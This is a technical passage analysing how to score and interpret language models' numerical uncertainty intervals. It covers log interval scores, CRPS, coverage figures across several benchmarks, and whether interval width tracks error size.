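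In natural logarithms, the model's distribution was centred 1.78 below the answer, a factor of about six, and had a standard deviation of 0.40. The average distance between two draws from it is about 0.45, and the credit for spread is half of that, 0.22. Sentinel's answer key is a narrow range rather than a single number, which reduces the score by another 0.05. This gives 1.78 − 0.22 − 0.05 = 1.51, the score that Sentinel reports. The model was off by 4.5 of its own standard deviations, yet its score is close to that of a single number with the same error.

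CRPS is rather tolerant of overprecision. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) notes that it can be lenient towards extreme mispredictions. Suppose a model's log errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If its forecasts reflect this uncertainty accurately, its average logarithmic CRPS is 0.56. If they express no uncertainty, the average rises by 41%, to 0.80. Shrinking its 90% intervals from the accurate width to a single point raises the average log interval score almost fourfold, from 4.1 to 16.0.

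The weighted interval score approximates CRPS well without requiring a full distribution from the model. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe it as a combination of the error of the median and the interval scores at several nominal levels. It splits into a part for width and separate penalties for overestimates and underestimates, so you can see where a bad score comes from.

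Another option is to run a model repeatedly and treat its answers as draws from a distribution, as *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) does. The score then measures the scatter of the answers, which may differ from the uncertainty the model would output if prompted for it.

### Where the truth falls in the predicted distribution

A single score doesn't show whether a model's estimates are too high, too low or too narrowly spread. Researchers check this with the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the share of the predicted distribution that lies below the true value. In the example, the PIT is 1.00, so practically the whole distribution was below the true value.

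Over many questions, the true answers' positions within a well-calibrated model's distributions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 0, the model tends to overestimate, and if they cluster near 1, it tends to underestimate. Clusters at both ends suggest that the distributions are too narrow, and a cluster in the middle suggests that they are too wide. Taking logarithms doesn't change the positions because it preserves order.

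Renda and colleagues use a coarser version with four bins, each of which should hold 25% of the true values. For every model family they tested, none newer than 2025, more than 25% of the true values fell in the lowest bin, so the models tended to overestimate. On questions about company finance, the highest bin also held more than 25%, which suggests that the distributions were too narrow as well.

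The positions don't show how large the misses are. An estimate six times too low and one a million times too low can both have a position of 1.00. An even spread of positions also doesn't show that the widths are informative, because the random Cauchy widths of Levi and colleagues produce perfectly even positions.

### Where logarithmic scoring fails or misleads

Zero has no logarithm, so a model's interval of 0 to 9 prize winners is infinitely wide on the log scale. Qin and Andriushchenko don't explain how they handle such cases. A common fix is to add a small number *a* to the bounds and the true value before taking logarithms. Bosse and colleagues use *a* = 1 and find that the offset makes little difference to values more than five times *a*.

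For smaller values, the choice of a can determine the result. The interval from 0 to 9 has a log width of 1 when a = 1 and almost 4 when a = 0.001. The offset also makes the result depend on the units again. With a = 1, an interval from 0 to 5 million people has a log width of 6.7 if the answer is given in people and 0.8 if it is given in millions of people.

Negative values, which can occur in profits, Celsius temperatures and price changes, are harder to handle because adding a small offset does not make their logarithms defined. *FinBench* (2026), which tests forecasts of financial returns, uses the raw interval score.

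The score for a percentage depends on whether the question asks for that percentage or its complement. Suppose a server is available 99.9% of the time and the upper bound of a model's 90% interval is 99%. The miss adds 0.08 to the log interval score. If the question asks for downtime instead, the true value is 0.1%, the lower bound is 1%, and the same miss adds 20. Using log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), would give both versions the same score and keep the score proper. Like the plain logarithm, log odds are undefined at 0%, and they are also undefined at 100%.

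Small percentages can also seem harder to estimate than they are. Qin and Andriushchenko find higher scores for several models when the true value is between 0 and 1, and suspect that models struggle with proportions. Another possible reason is that small absolute differences between small numbers can be large ratios. An inflation forecast of 0.4% when the true figure is 0.1% is off by 0.6 orders of magnitude, though few people would call it a bad forecast.

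Logarithmic scoring can penalize errors too lightly when everyone already knows the rough size of the answer. If a model says that a twentieth-century event happened between the years 1000 and 2000, its interval is useless but has a log width of only 0.3. A twofold error in a drug dose can be dangerous, but the point score that Sentinel uses for realFP deducts only 0.1 out of 1 for a twofold error. Greenberg recommends linear scoring for questions whose answers have similar scales, such as dates, and log scoring for positive quantities that span many orders of magnitude.

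On Fermi problems, a few terrible answers can dominate the average score. The worst answer in Fortuna and Bertalanič's data is off by 142 orders of magnitude. A narrow 90% interval around it would add about 2,840 points to the total penalty, or 5.4 to the average over all 529 questions. Capping the penalty would prevent this but make the score improper, since a forecaster could ignore how bad the worst misses are. Greenberg accepts this trade-off in a training app for people, where one bad guess shouldn't ruin a player's total.

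Finally, some reports don't state the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms make every score 2.3 times as large as base 10, so the 21 in the example above becomes 48. The better models in Qin and Andriushchenko's study score around 7, with no base given. Such a score is equivalent to a hit with an interval about seven orders of magnitude wide if the logarithms are base 10, or three if they are natural. Sentinel doesn't state the base for the concrete question either. In base 10, its figure of −1.78 would mean an estimate 60 times too low, but judging by the model's own numbers, the estimate was about six times too low.

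### Why a good average score does not prove error tracking

The log interval score distinguishes the two invented models from the first section, even though they have the same estimates and the same 90% coverage. The flat model, with a log width of 4 on every question, scores 6.0 on average, while the selective model, with wide intervals only where its errors are large, scores 1.52. No constant width would improve on 6.0 for those ten errors, so the whole difference comes from varying the widths with the size of the errors.

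Gneiting and Raftery show the same effect in a simulation in which some values are much harder to predict than others. Two methods each produced 100,000 intervals, with the same centres and about 95% coverage. One method's intervals were slightly narrower on average, 3.79 against 4.00, but they shrank to a single point where the uncertainty was greatest. Its misses were larger and its score was worse, 10.64 against 9.55.

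These comparisons work because the estimates are the same. A third model could give every interval a log width of 1 and have absolute log errors that are all below 0.5, except for one of 0.51. Its coverage would also be 90%, and its average score would be 1.02, better than the selective model's 1.52. Someone who needs good estimates should prefer it, but because its widths are all equal, they don't indicate which of its answers is the worst.

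The score can also mislead in the other direction. Dividing all the selective model's interval widths by four doesn't change how well they track its errors, but it raises the model's average score to 7.5, which would rank it last of the three.

*Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) reports coverage and average width beside the score. Doing the same here would show that the widths in that case are narrow, but not that they follow the errors. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) also measures how much the widths vary, which would identify the two models with constant widths. But random widths vary too, so a test of error tracking has to compare each width with the error on the same question.

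## How often stated intervals contain the true value

Studies of stated intervals most often report coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Bahaj and colleagues take the method from research on human judgment. They cite Alpert and Raiffa for asking people to give an interval around their best guess, and Soll and Klayman for scoring the intervals by coverage. People do badly at this task. In Yaniv and Foster's experiment, described earlier, 95% intervals contained the true value 43% of the time. A model whose 95% intervals contain it 60% of the time is also overprecise, but less so than the experiment's 43 participants were on their questions.

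### Small networks trained to give intervals

Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) ran the first large test on language models in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*. They gathered numerical questions from trivia, school mathematics and reading-comprehension datasets into a set called IntervalQA, with 6,170 questions for testing. They then trained DeBERTa-v3, a family of small models that encode text rather than write it, to output a best estimate and ten intervals at nominal levels from 50% to 95%. Each interval extends the one below it by a non-negative amount at both ends, so the intervals cannot shrink as the level rises. If too few answers in a training batch fell inside the intervals at some level, the training penalty pushed the bounds toward the missed answers. Otherwise, it pushed the bounds together.

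Zou and colleagues sorted the test questions by their true answers, split them into equal groups and compared each group's coverage with the nominal level. The root-mean-square gap, averaged over the ten levels, was 19.1 percentage points for the smallest network (22 million parameters) and 13.5 for the largest (304 million). This measure doesn't show whether the intervals were too narrow or too wide. Even a perfect forecaster would have some gap, because sorting by the true answer puts surprisingly high answers together at one end and surprisingly low ones at the other. Still, these networks were trained directly for coverage, unlike most of the chatbots in later studies, as far as is publicly known.

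### Coverage that stays flat as the requested level rises

Epstein and colleagues tested three small commercial models, all since superseded, on FermiEval's 500 test questions: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model (Grok-3-mini in the paper's text, Grok 4 Fast in its results). They asked each model for two whole numbers, L and U, so that the interval from 10^L to 10^U would contain the answer with the requested confidence. The models could reason briefly and use at most 256 tokens.

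The 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time on average. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was essentially flat, at 63% for nominal 90% intervals, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. With 500 questions, each of these figures has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the dip at 95% is probably noise.

When GPT-4o-mini's 99% intervals missed the true value, they missed by about 3.3 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of nearly 2,000. This estimate comes from its average interval score of 237.57, where the score is the interval's width plus 200 times its distance from the true value. If the intervals were three orders wide on average, the average distance was (237.57 − 3) / 200 = 1.17 orders, counting hits as zero. Assuming a width of ten orders would lower this only to 1.14. Because 36% of the intervals missed, dividing the average distance by 0.36 gives the average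 miss. For the other two models, the average distance, again counting hits as zero, was about 1.6 orders.

A few extreme questions may account for much of the average miss, so the typical miss could be much smaller. The answers in FermiEval range from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰, and a single miss by 50 orders of magnitude adds 0.1 to the average over 500 questions.

The answer format contributes to the low coverage. The prompt told the model to set L equal to U if enough of the probability was on one power of ten, and such an interval misses unless the exponent is exactly right. Whole-number bounds also rule out small adjustments. Under a bell curve, going from 90% to 95% widens an interval of three orders of magnitude to only 3.6. But Epstein and colleagues also requested 99.8% intervals, which should be almost twice as wide as 90% ones, a difference that whole numbers can easily express.

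Bahaj and colleagues tested a wider range of levels, from 60% to 95%, on two old OpenAI models. They used 3,262 questions from a dataset about company financial reports, 2,058 from medical exams and 1,606 from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions and kept only those with a numerical answer. With the plain prompt, coverage was as follows:

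| Questions | Model | Nominal 60% | Nominal 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reports | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Financial reports | GPT-4o-mini | 17.0% | 21.1% |
| Medicine | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49.4% | 48.3% |
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 60.4% | 60.3% |
| General knowledge | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.0% | 59.4% |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o-mini | 68.9% | 67.1% |

When a model's coverage is about the same at every requested confidence level, whether it looks overprecise depends on the level. On general knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini's intervals were too narrow for 95% confidence and too wide for 60%. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised its coverage on these questions to about 80% at every level, but made almost no difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

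The prompt template has a place for the question but none for the financial report it is about, which may explain the very low figures for financial reports. Anyone estimating a company's revenue growth without seeing its accounts can only guess and should give a very wide interval, but the models did not give very wide intervals.

The near-zero correlation between requested level and interval length, described earlier, is weaker evidence than it looks. Bahaj and colleagues found correlations between −0.009 and 0.012, but they used raw lengths, so the intervals for answers in the trillions dominate the calculation. One general-knowledge answer is nearly 10 trillion, which alone makes the standard deviation of the answers about 20 times their mean. If interval lengths vary that much, a model that widened every interval exactly as a bell curve requires would show a correlation of only about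 0.014. The flat coverage is better evidence, because intervals that more than doubled in width between the 60% and 95% levels should have contained noticeably more of the true answers.

An error in the prompt may have affected the models' answers. The prompt describes the lower bound as a number so low that the answer has only a certain chance of being below it. For a 90% interval that chance should be 5%, but the printed formula gives 55%. The error may be in the paper rather than in the prompt the models received, and the prompt's next sentence states the requirement correctly.

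### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation for flat coverage, which they call the perception tunnel. Suppose a model has, in some sense, a full probability distribution for the answer. In each query it perceives only a continuous slice of that distribution, containing a share β of the probability, and treats the slice as if it were the whole. The slice starts at a random place each time. Asked for a 90% interval, the model cuts 5% of the slice from each end, so the interval contains 90% of the slice and 0.9β of the full distribution. If the full distribution is accurate, then

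coverage = β × nominal level

Coverage levels off at β as the requested level approaches 100%. FermiEval suggests a β of about 0.65:

| Nominal level | Predicted coverage for β = 0.65 | GPT-4o-mini's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58.5% | 63% |
| 95% | 61.8% | 59% |
| 99% | 64.4% | 64% |

The match at 99% doesn't test the hypothesis, because the value of β was estimated from that result. Between the 90% and 99% confidence levels, predicted coverage rises by six percentage points, while observed coverage rises by one. Given the sampling error, the three figures fit the hypothesis reasonably well, but they fit a constant coverage of 62% at least as well.

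The hypothesis does not hold at lower confidence levels. In the study by Bahaj and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's 95% intervals covered 67% of the general-knowledge answers, which implies a β of 0.71. Its 60% intervals should then have covered 42%, but they covered 69%. The hypothesis cannot explain coverage above the nominal level, because β cannot exceed 1.

Repeated answers provide another test. If the slice moves at random, three intervals for the same question should lie in different places, and a combined interval from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound should cover much more than one interval does. On average, three random starting points span half the distance the slice can move, so the combined interval should gain half of the unseen share, 1 − β. Bahaj and colleagues combined three of GPT-4o-mini's intervals in this way. At the 95% level, the hypothesis predicts coverage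 of 82% on general knowledge, 79% on medicine and 60% on financial reports. The combined intervals covered 76%, 71% and 36%. Either the model's intervals move less than the hypothesis requires or the full distribution is wrong, and the full distribution is very unlikely to be right on the financial questions.

Epstein and colleagues prove that, if the hypothesis holds, one can recover the correct bounds by asking many times and taking a low quantile of the lower bounds and a high quantile of the upper ones. They report no experiment on this. They also suggest, as a possible mechanism, that writing out one line of reasoning commits a model to the assumptions in it, which leaves it less uncertain than it would be overall. Someone who has just decided that a city has 200 piano tuners per million people will give a narrower range than someone still unsure of that figure. This mechanism is plausible,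 but they did not measure it.

Flat coverage has simpler possible explanations. A model may have learned what a typical interval looks like and produce one of that width whatever percentage the prompt contains. Or it may widen its intervals properly as the percentage rises but capture few more true values, because most of its misses are large. Adding half an order of magnitude to each side helps little if the misses average more than three orders. Average widths at each level would help to separate these explanations, but Epstein and colleagues don't report them. Wrong answer keys, as shown earlier, are probably too rare to explain the flat coverage.

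### Population statistics and the meaning of "95% confidence interval"

Fairly recent models had their lowest recorded coverage on questions where errors of several orders of magnitude are rare. Hobor and colleagues wrote 400 questions about population statistics, 100 from each of four datasets: personality tests, a US health survey, health figures by country, and job listings with salaries. They computed the answers from raw data so that models could not just recall published figures. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were new in late 2025 and have since been replaced. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

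Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning did not consistently help. Hobor and colleagues ran nine of the models at low, medium and high reasoning effort where those settings existed, and found no significant difference in coverage when they pooled the models. Intervals did get wider relative to the estimates at higher effort, but the extra width seems to have been on the wrong questions or too small to matter. Comparisons between settings are also not very reliable, because the number of questions that models declined or failed to answer varied by setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions at low effort, mostly because it ran out of tokens while reasoning, but answered all of them at high effort.

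In one sample prompt, Hobor and colleagues ask for the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness, along with "a 95% confidence interval". They want a credible interval, a range that reflects all of the model's uncertainty. But statisticians usually take a confidence interval around a survey percentage to mean sampling error, the uncertainty from surveying only part of the population. A model that read the phrase this way would give the margin of error a survey would report and leave out the possibility that its own estimate is far off.

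If the models' intervals covered only sampling error, coverage could be this low. The smallest groups in the data have around 500 respondents, which gives a sampling margin of about ±3.5 percentage points for a true share of 20%. Opus 4.5's median error was about 23% of the true value, or 4.6 points for the same share. If errors follow a bell curve with that median size, an interval of ±3.5 points contains the true value 39% of the time. The same calculation gives about 21% for GPT-5.2 and 10% for Haiku 4.5, whose errors are larger. The reported figures are 42.6% for Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for Haiku 4.5.

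The agreement is striking for a calculation that applies one share and one group size to all four datasets. It suggests that the models' intervals varied less in width than their errors did in size, so coverage mostly reflected accuracy. It doesn't establish that the models based their intervals on surveys, because any habit of giving margins of about 17% either side of the estimate would produce the same coverage. Repeating the questions with a prompt that specifies which kinds of uncertainty to include would settle this, but Hobor and colleagues did not try it.

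Web search did not reliably help either. In a small trial with 25 questions per dataset, it increased the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. GPT-5.2's error fell by about half, but with so few questions, the change could be due to chance. The trial measured accuracy, and Hobor and colleagues give no coverage figures for it.

### Forecasts of quantities in the news

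Many of the same models did much better on QuantSightBench. Its 1,000 questions, which Qin and Andriushchenko generated from news articles, have answers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. One question is about the size of the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, which was 117.6 million ounces. In the main test, models could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025. They were told to give a 90% "prediction interval" and to use wide intervals if they found nothing relevant.

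None of the eleven models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. Two open-weight models had the lowest coverage, GLM-4.7 with 62.7% and DeepSeek v3.2 with 61.5%. Newer models generally had higher coverage than their predecessors from the same company.

Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. Unlike the older models, these gave wider intervals as the requested level rose, but coverage still fell short of that level, and the shortfall grew. Leaving the percentage out of the prompt made intervals narrower, and coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Opus 4.6. So a "plausible range" that a model offers unprompted probably contains the true value well under 90% of the time.

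Reasoning effort mattered for some models. With background text but no search tool, coverage changed as follows:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so Opus 4.5's seven-point gain is clearly real, but the changes for GPT-5.1 could be noise. Perhaps the extra reasoning helps here and not on population statistics because the background text gives a model something to reason about.

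Qin and Andriushchenko report that background text generally improved coverage and interval scores, and that letting models search improved them further, especially for the weaker models, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. But GPT-5.1's intervals contained the true value 74.6% of the time with the search tool, less often than at any effort level with background text alone. Sonnet 4.5's coverage was also lower with search, at 68.0%. Finding relevant articles may increase a model's confidence more than its accuracy.

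Stated intervals contained the true value about 86% of the time on questions where a model searched once and 65% of the time where it searched five times. Models search again when they haven't found the answer, so the number of searches mostly indicates how hard the question is, and the extra searches are unlikely to have caused the drop.

Coverage also fell as the true values got larger. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several covered less than half of those above 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models lack a good sense of scale. Small counts are also easier to cover, since an interval from 2 to 6 includes half of the whole numbers from 1 to 10. As in IntervalQA, grouping by the true value gives the top group more than its share of answers that were higher than expected, but this effect is probably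 too small to explain a drop of this size.

### Models from 2026

On some kinds of question, the best recent models' intervals have contained the true value about as often as stated, or more often. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) tested ten models on forecasting the effects of operational changes at fictional banks' customer call centres, such as cutting two staff or adding an AI voice agent. A simulator determines the true effects, using real call records from 1999 to 2003 and assumptions about what AI tools do. For each change, a model gives an estimate and an 80% interval for the effect on each of five outcomes, including waiting time and the share of callers who hang up.

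The leading forecasters' intervals contained the simulated effect 80% to 100% of the time, so they were wide enough and perhaps too wide. GPT-6 Astra had the best forecast scores, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. But for two smaller models of the same generation, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, coverage was often only 11% to 50%. All the models overstated some effects, and narrow intervals are more likely to miss the true value when that happens. For example, the models expected a voice agent to increase repeat calls by about half a percentage point, but the increase in the simulation was 0.1 points.

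A simulator's assumptions can differ from reality, so Siddiqui and Perera also had models forecast 33 real changes, such as software teams adopting AI coding tools. They disguised the organizations and excluded cases where a model seemed to know the outcome. Models with higher coverage on the simulated banks tended to have higher coverage on the real changes (correlation 0.78). This supports the ranking of the models, but it doesn't show whether their 80% intervals covered 80% of the real outcomes.

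Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, reports that language models' 80% intervals for the results of economics experiments contained the true value about 80% of the time. She had the models forecast results from the experiments' published plans, without web access, and scored the forecasts against papers released after the models' training data ended. Each interval ran from the model's stated 10th percentile to its 90th. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, and the models range from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra.

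She instructed the models to include both their uncertainty about the effect and the sampling variability of the study, which removes the ambiguity in the prompt about conscientious Germans. This also makes good coverage easier in one respect, because a model can work out a fair part of the uncertainty from the planned number of participants. For GPT-6 Astra, adjusting for sampling error reduces the average squared error from 0.021 to 0.015 on the somewhat smaller set of questions that allows the adjustment.

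Some results from 2026 are worse. *CausalDS* (2026) tests AI agents that analyse data to estimate the effect of one variable on another, with a 95% interval. Interval calibration was the weakest area for every model. The agents often chose a valid method but gave an interval that was too narrow.

Forecasting tournaments offer indirect evidence. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of leading AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. On the 21 numeric questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, the bots outscored the professionals by an average of 3.5 points per question. With so few questions, that small lead could easily be luck. A year earlier, the bots had trailed by 23.2 points. The scores depend on the whole probability distribution, so forecasts that were much too narrow would have scored poorly. However, the scores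 do not measure how often either team's intervals contained the answer.

### Why coverage differs so much between studies

The studies use different nominal levels, so their raw coverage figures are hard to compare. A rough common measure is how much wider the intervals would have to be to reach their nominal coverage, assuming errors follow a normal distribution centred on the estimate. For example, 90% intervals that contain the true value 79.1% of the time would need to be 1.3 times as wide.

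| Study | Questions | Nominal level | Coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaniv and Foster (people) | General knowledge | 95% | 43% | 3.5 times |
| Bahaj and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Finance, medicine, general knowledge | 95% | 21–67% | 2.0–7.3 times |
| Epstein and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Fermi problems | 99% | 64% | 2.8 times |
| Hobor and colleagues, eleven models | Population statistics | 95% | 9–44% | 3.4–17 times |
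| Qin and Andriushchenko, eleven models | Quantities in the news | 90% | 62–79% | 1.3–1.9 times |
| Siddiqui and Perera, leading models | Simulated call centres | 80% | 80–100% | none |
| Siddiqui and Perera, two smaller models | Simulated call centres | 80% | often 11–50% | 1.9–9.3 times |

When a few errors are enormous, the last column understates how much wider the intervals needed to be. It gives a factor of 3.5 for the people's intervals, but Yaniv and Foster put the true factor at about 17.

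Model generation explains only part of the variation in coverage. Claude Opus 4.5 appears in two of these studies. Its 95% intervals covered 42.6% of the population statistics, while its 90% intervals covered 65% to 73% of the news quantities. Coverage was higher in the second study despite the lower requested level, so the difference must come from the questions and prompts. Within a single study, newer and larger models usually do better. But Claude Haiku 5.5, from late 2026, can be as overprecise on call centres as much older models are on trivia.

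The type of question probably matters most. A forecaster of next quarter's silver deficit can start from last quarter's and consider how much such figures usually change. There is no similar starting point for estimating the share of Germans with an extreme personality score. Some of the news questions hardly require forecasting. One is about how many deaths from the June 2025 Air India crash had been confirmed by that October. The crash happened within the period the searchable articles cover, so a model that finds the figure can give a narrow interval and be right.

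Prompt wording has the next largest effect on coverage, though nobody has properly isolated it. On QuantSightBench, stating a confidence level in the prompt raised coverage by about seven percentage points. Whole-number exponents, a garbled definition of the lower bound and the phrase "confidence interval" could each have reduced coverage in other tests. For the stronger models, retrieval made less difference than wording.

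The good results are also limited evidence about thousandfold errors. Effects on waiting times or test scores have a fairly predictable size, so a model that knows the usual range can cover most outcomes without judging each question separately. Fermi problems have no such range, and the coverage figures for them come from GPT-4o-mini and other models of its time. GPT-6 Astra's intervals might contain the true value much more often on those problems, but good coverage on call centres is weak evidence that they would.

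## Whether wider intervals and lower confidence go with larger errors

Neither coverage nor a good interval score shows whether a model's widest intervals go with its largest errors. Few researchers have tested this directly, and it is not entirely clear what the two main studies of interval width measured.

### Two ways to measure error tracking

The usual measure is the rank correlation between log width and absolute log error across the questions one model answers. If the model gives confidence scores instead of intervals, 100 minus the confidence can replace the width.

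Even if a model's interval widths match the spread of its errors perfectly, the correlation between width and error size will be below 1, because a wide interval means only that a large error is possible. For example, if the model's log errors follow a bell curve whose spread is ten times as large on half the questions as on the other half, the rank correlation is 0.76. If the spread is only twice as large, the correlation is 0.35. A low correlation may therefore mean only that the questions were about equally hard, and correlations from different question sets are difficult to compare.

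Rank correlation also ignores how much larger one error is than another. In the made-up example with ten questions, the absolute log errors ran from 0.02 to 3. Suppose a model gives its narrowest interval to the worst answer, which is off by a factor of a thousand, and orders the other nine widths perfectly. The correlation is still 0.45, although a user who relied on the widths would trust the worst answer most.

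We can detect this failure by dropping the least certain answers and averaging the error of the rest. Both models have an average absolute log error of 0.53 over all ten questions. Without the two widest intervals, the average falls to 0.10 for the selective model, the lowest possible, but only to 0.45 for the model with the misplaced thousandfold error. If two answers were dropped at random, the expected average would stay at 0.53. One extreme error can dominate such an average, so it makes sense to cap errors first, as Fortuna and Bertalanič do at five orders of magnitude.

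### Distributions for health, finance and pay

Renda and colleagues designed OpenEstimate around quantities that a model could estimate by reasoning but probably couldn't recall. They filtered large datasets by up to three randomly chosen conditions and averaged one variable over the remaining rows. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. They kept a condition only if it moved the average by at least 5%. The benchmark has 178 such statistics: 74 from a US health survey (NHANES), 61 from a database of company finance (PitchBook) and 43 from job listings with salaries (Glassdoor).

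For each statistic, each model chose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and set its parameters. The prompt asked for uncertainty about the average, not variation between individuals, which avoided the ambiguity of asking for a "95% confidence interval". The six models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all since superseded.

To judge accuracy, Renda and colleagues compared the models with small random samples from the same subgroup, for instance five diabetic patients. They also combined the model's distribution with the sample and checked whether the result was closer to the truth than the sample alone. The results for o4-mini were as follows:

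| Data | Model beats 5 records | Model beats 30 records | Model plus 5 records beats the 5 alone | Model plus 30 records beats the 30 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 74.3% | 37.8% | 70.4% | 50.4% |
| Finance | 50.8% | 50.8% | 69.6% | 81.6% |
| Pay | 37.0% | 8.7% | 71.4% | 70.5% |

The paper summarizes the models' beliefs as worth about five samples. This overstates their accuracy on pay, where even the best model's CRPS (the score for full distributions, where lower is better) was 2.4 times that of the five records. On finance, every model except the small Llama scored within about 13% of the five records.

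The last two columns are indirect evidence about the widths. When a distribution is combined with data, it gets more weight the narrower it is, so a narrow, wrong distribution will outweigh good data. On pay, o4-mini's own estimate was more accurate than the estimate from 30 records only 9% of the time, yet adding its distribution to those records improved the estimate 70% of the time. Its distributions must usually have been wide enough for the data to have more influence on the result. These percentages count how often the estimate improved but don't measure the size of the changes, so there could be a few cases where the model's distribution made the estimate much worse.

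The distributions were clearly too narrow on finance. Under a bell curve, 80% of the true values should lie within 1.3 standard deviations of the model's mean. For the best models, the range that held 80% of the true values extended three standard deviations from the mean on finance, but no more than two on health and pay.

Renda and colleagues then computed the rank correlation between uncertainty and accuracy for each model and dataset. They conclude that uncertainty is a good guide to accuracy on health but not necessarily on finance or pay, and that the correlations differ more between datasets than between models. They show the correlations only as colours on a chart, without values. In the abstract, they call the relationship between accuracy and confidence weak "across the board", which is hard to reconcile with the result for health.

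The difference between datasets may come mostly from the scales of the variables rather than from the models' ability to estimate their own errors. The health statistics include 14 averages without any conditions, such as total cholesterol, while the finance statistics include four and the pay statistics only one. The health questions therefore probably cover more variables, in more units, which alone can produce a correlation between the width of a distribution and the size of the error. Suppose a model always gives a standard deviation of 10% of its estimate. The standard deviation is then 19 for a cholesterol level of 190 and 0.1 for a blood mercury level of 1. If the model is off by 5% on cholesterol and by 30% on mercury, the errors are 9.5 and 0.3. Cholesterol has both the wider distribution and the larger error, although the relative error is six times larger for mercury.

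Renda and colleagues don't mention adjusting this correlation for units, so differences in scale may inflate it, as they may have done in Yaniv and Foster's experiment. Ranking by log width and absolute log error would remove the effect of units, and the models' distributions contain the information needed to do this. The pay questions are all about salaries, so they may be so similar in difficulty that even a model with perfect self-knowledge would get a low correlation.

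The results also have little bearing on thousandfold errors. Only Llama 3.1 8B had an average error orders of magnitude larger than the other models', because it misread units, so Renda and colleagues excluded it from most of their analysis. Its distributions for the health statistics had a CRPS 19 times that of the five records, but the paper doesn't examine whether those distributions were wider where the model had the unit wrong.

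Renda and colleagues varied the system prompt, the temperature or reasoning effort, and the way they asked o4-mini and GPT-4o for a distribution, but none of these changes made an important difference.

### Relative width on news questions

Qin and Andriushchenko checked whether wider intervals go with larger errors in QuantSightBench, where models with a search tool gave 90% intervals for quantities in the news. They expressed each interval's width and its error, the distance from its midpoint to the true value, as fractions of the true value. In all eleven models, relative error rose with relative width. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models adjust their uncertainty to the difficulty of the question to some degree, though far from perfectly and with large differences between models.

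As the flat model showed, dividing by the true value can create a trend by itself. To see how strong the trend can be, imagine a model that gives the interval from *m*/10 to 10*m* whatever its best estimate *m*. If the true value is 100 and *m* is exactly right, the interval runs from 10 to 1,000. Its width is 990 and its midpoint is 505, so the relative width is 9.9 and the relative error is 4.05. The same calculation for other estimates gives:

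| Best estimate | Relative width | Relative error of the midpoint | Log width | Absolute log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times too low | 0.099 | 0.95 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times too low | 0.99 | 0.495 | 2 | 1 |
| Exactly right | 9.9 | 4.05 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 times too high | 99 | 49.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 times too high | 990 | 504 | 2 | 2 |

Across these five rows, relative width and relative error have a rank correlation of 0.90, even though the log width is the same in every row. Relative error is also misleading because it makes the estimate that is ten times too low appear more accurate than the one that is exactly right.

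Measuring error from an interval's midpoint can also make wide intervals appear to go with large errors when the model's best estimates have no error. Suppose the true value is 100 and a model's best estimate is always 100, but the widths of its intervals are random. If it gives an interval from 50 to 200, the midpoint is 125 and the relative error is 0.25. If it gives 10 to 1,000, the midpoint is 505 and the relative error is 4.05. Widening the interval around the same estimate on a logarithmic scale moves the midpoint up. Models in QuantSightBench are prompted for a median as well as the two bounds, and measuring the error from the median would avoid this problem.

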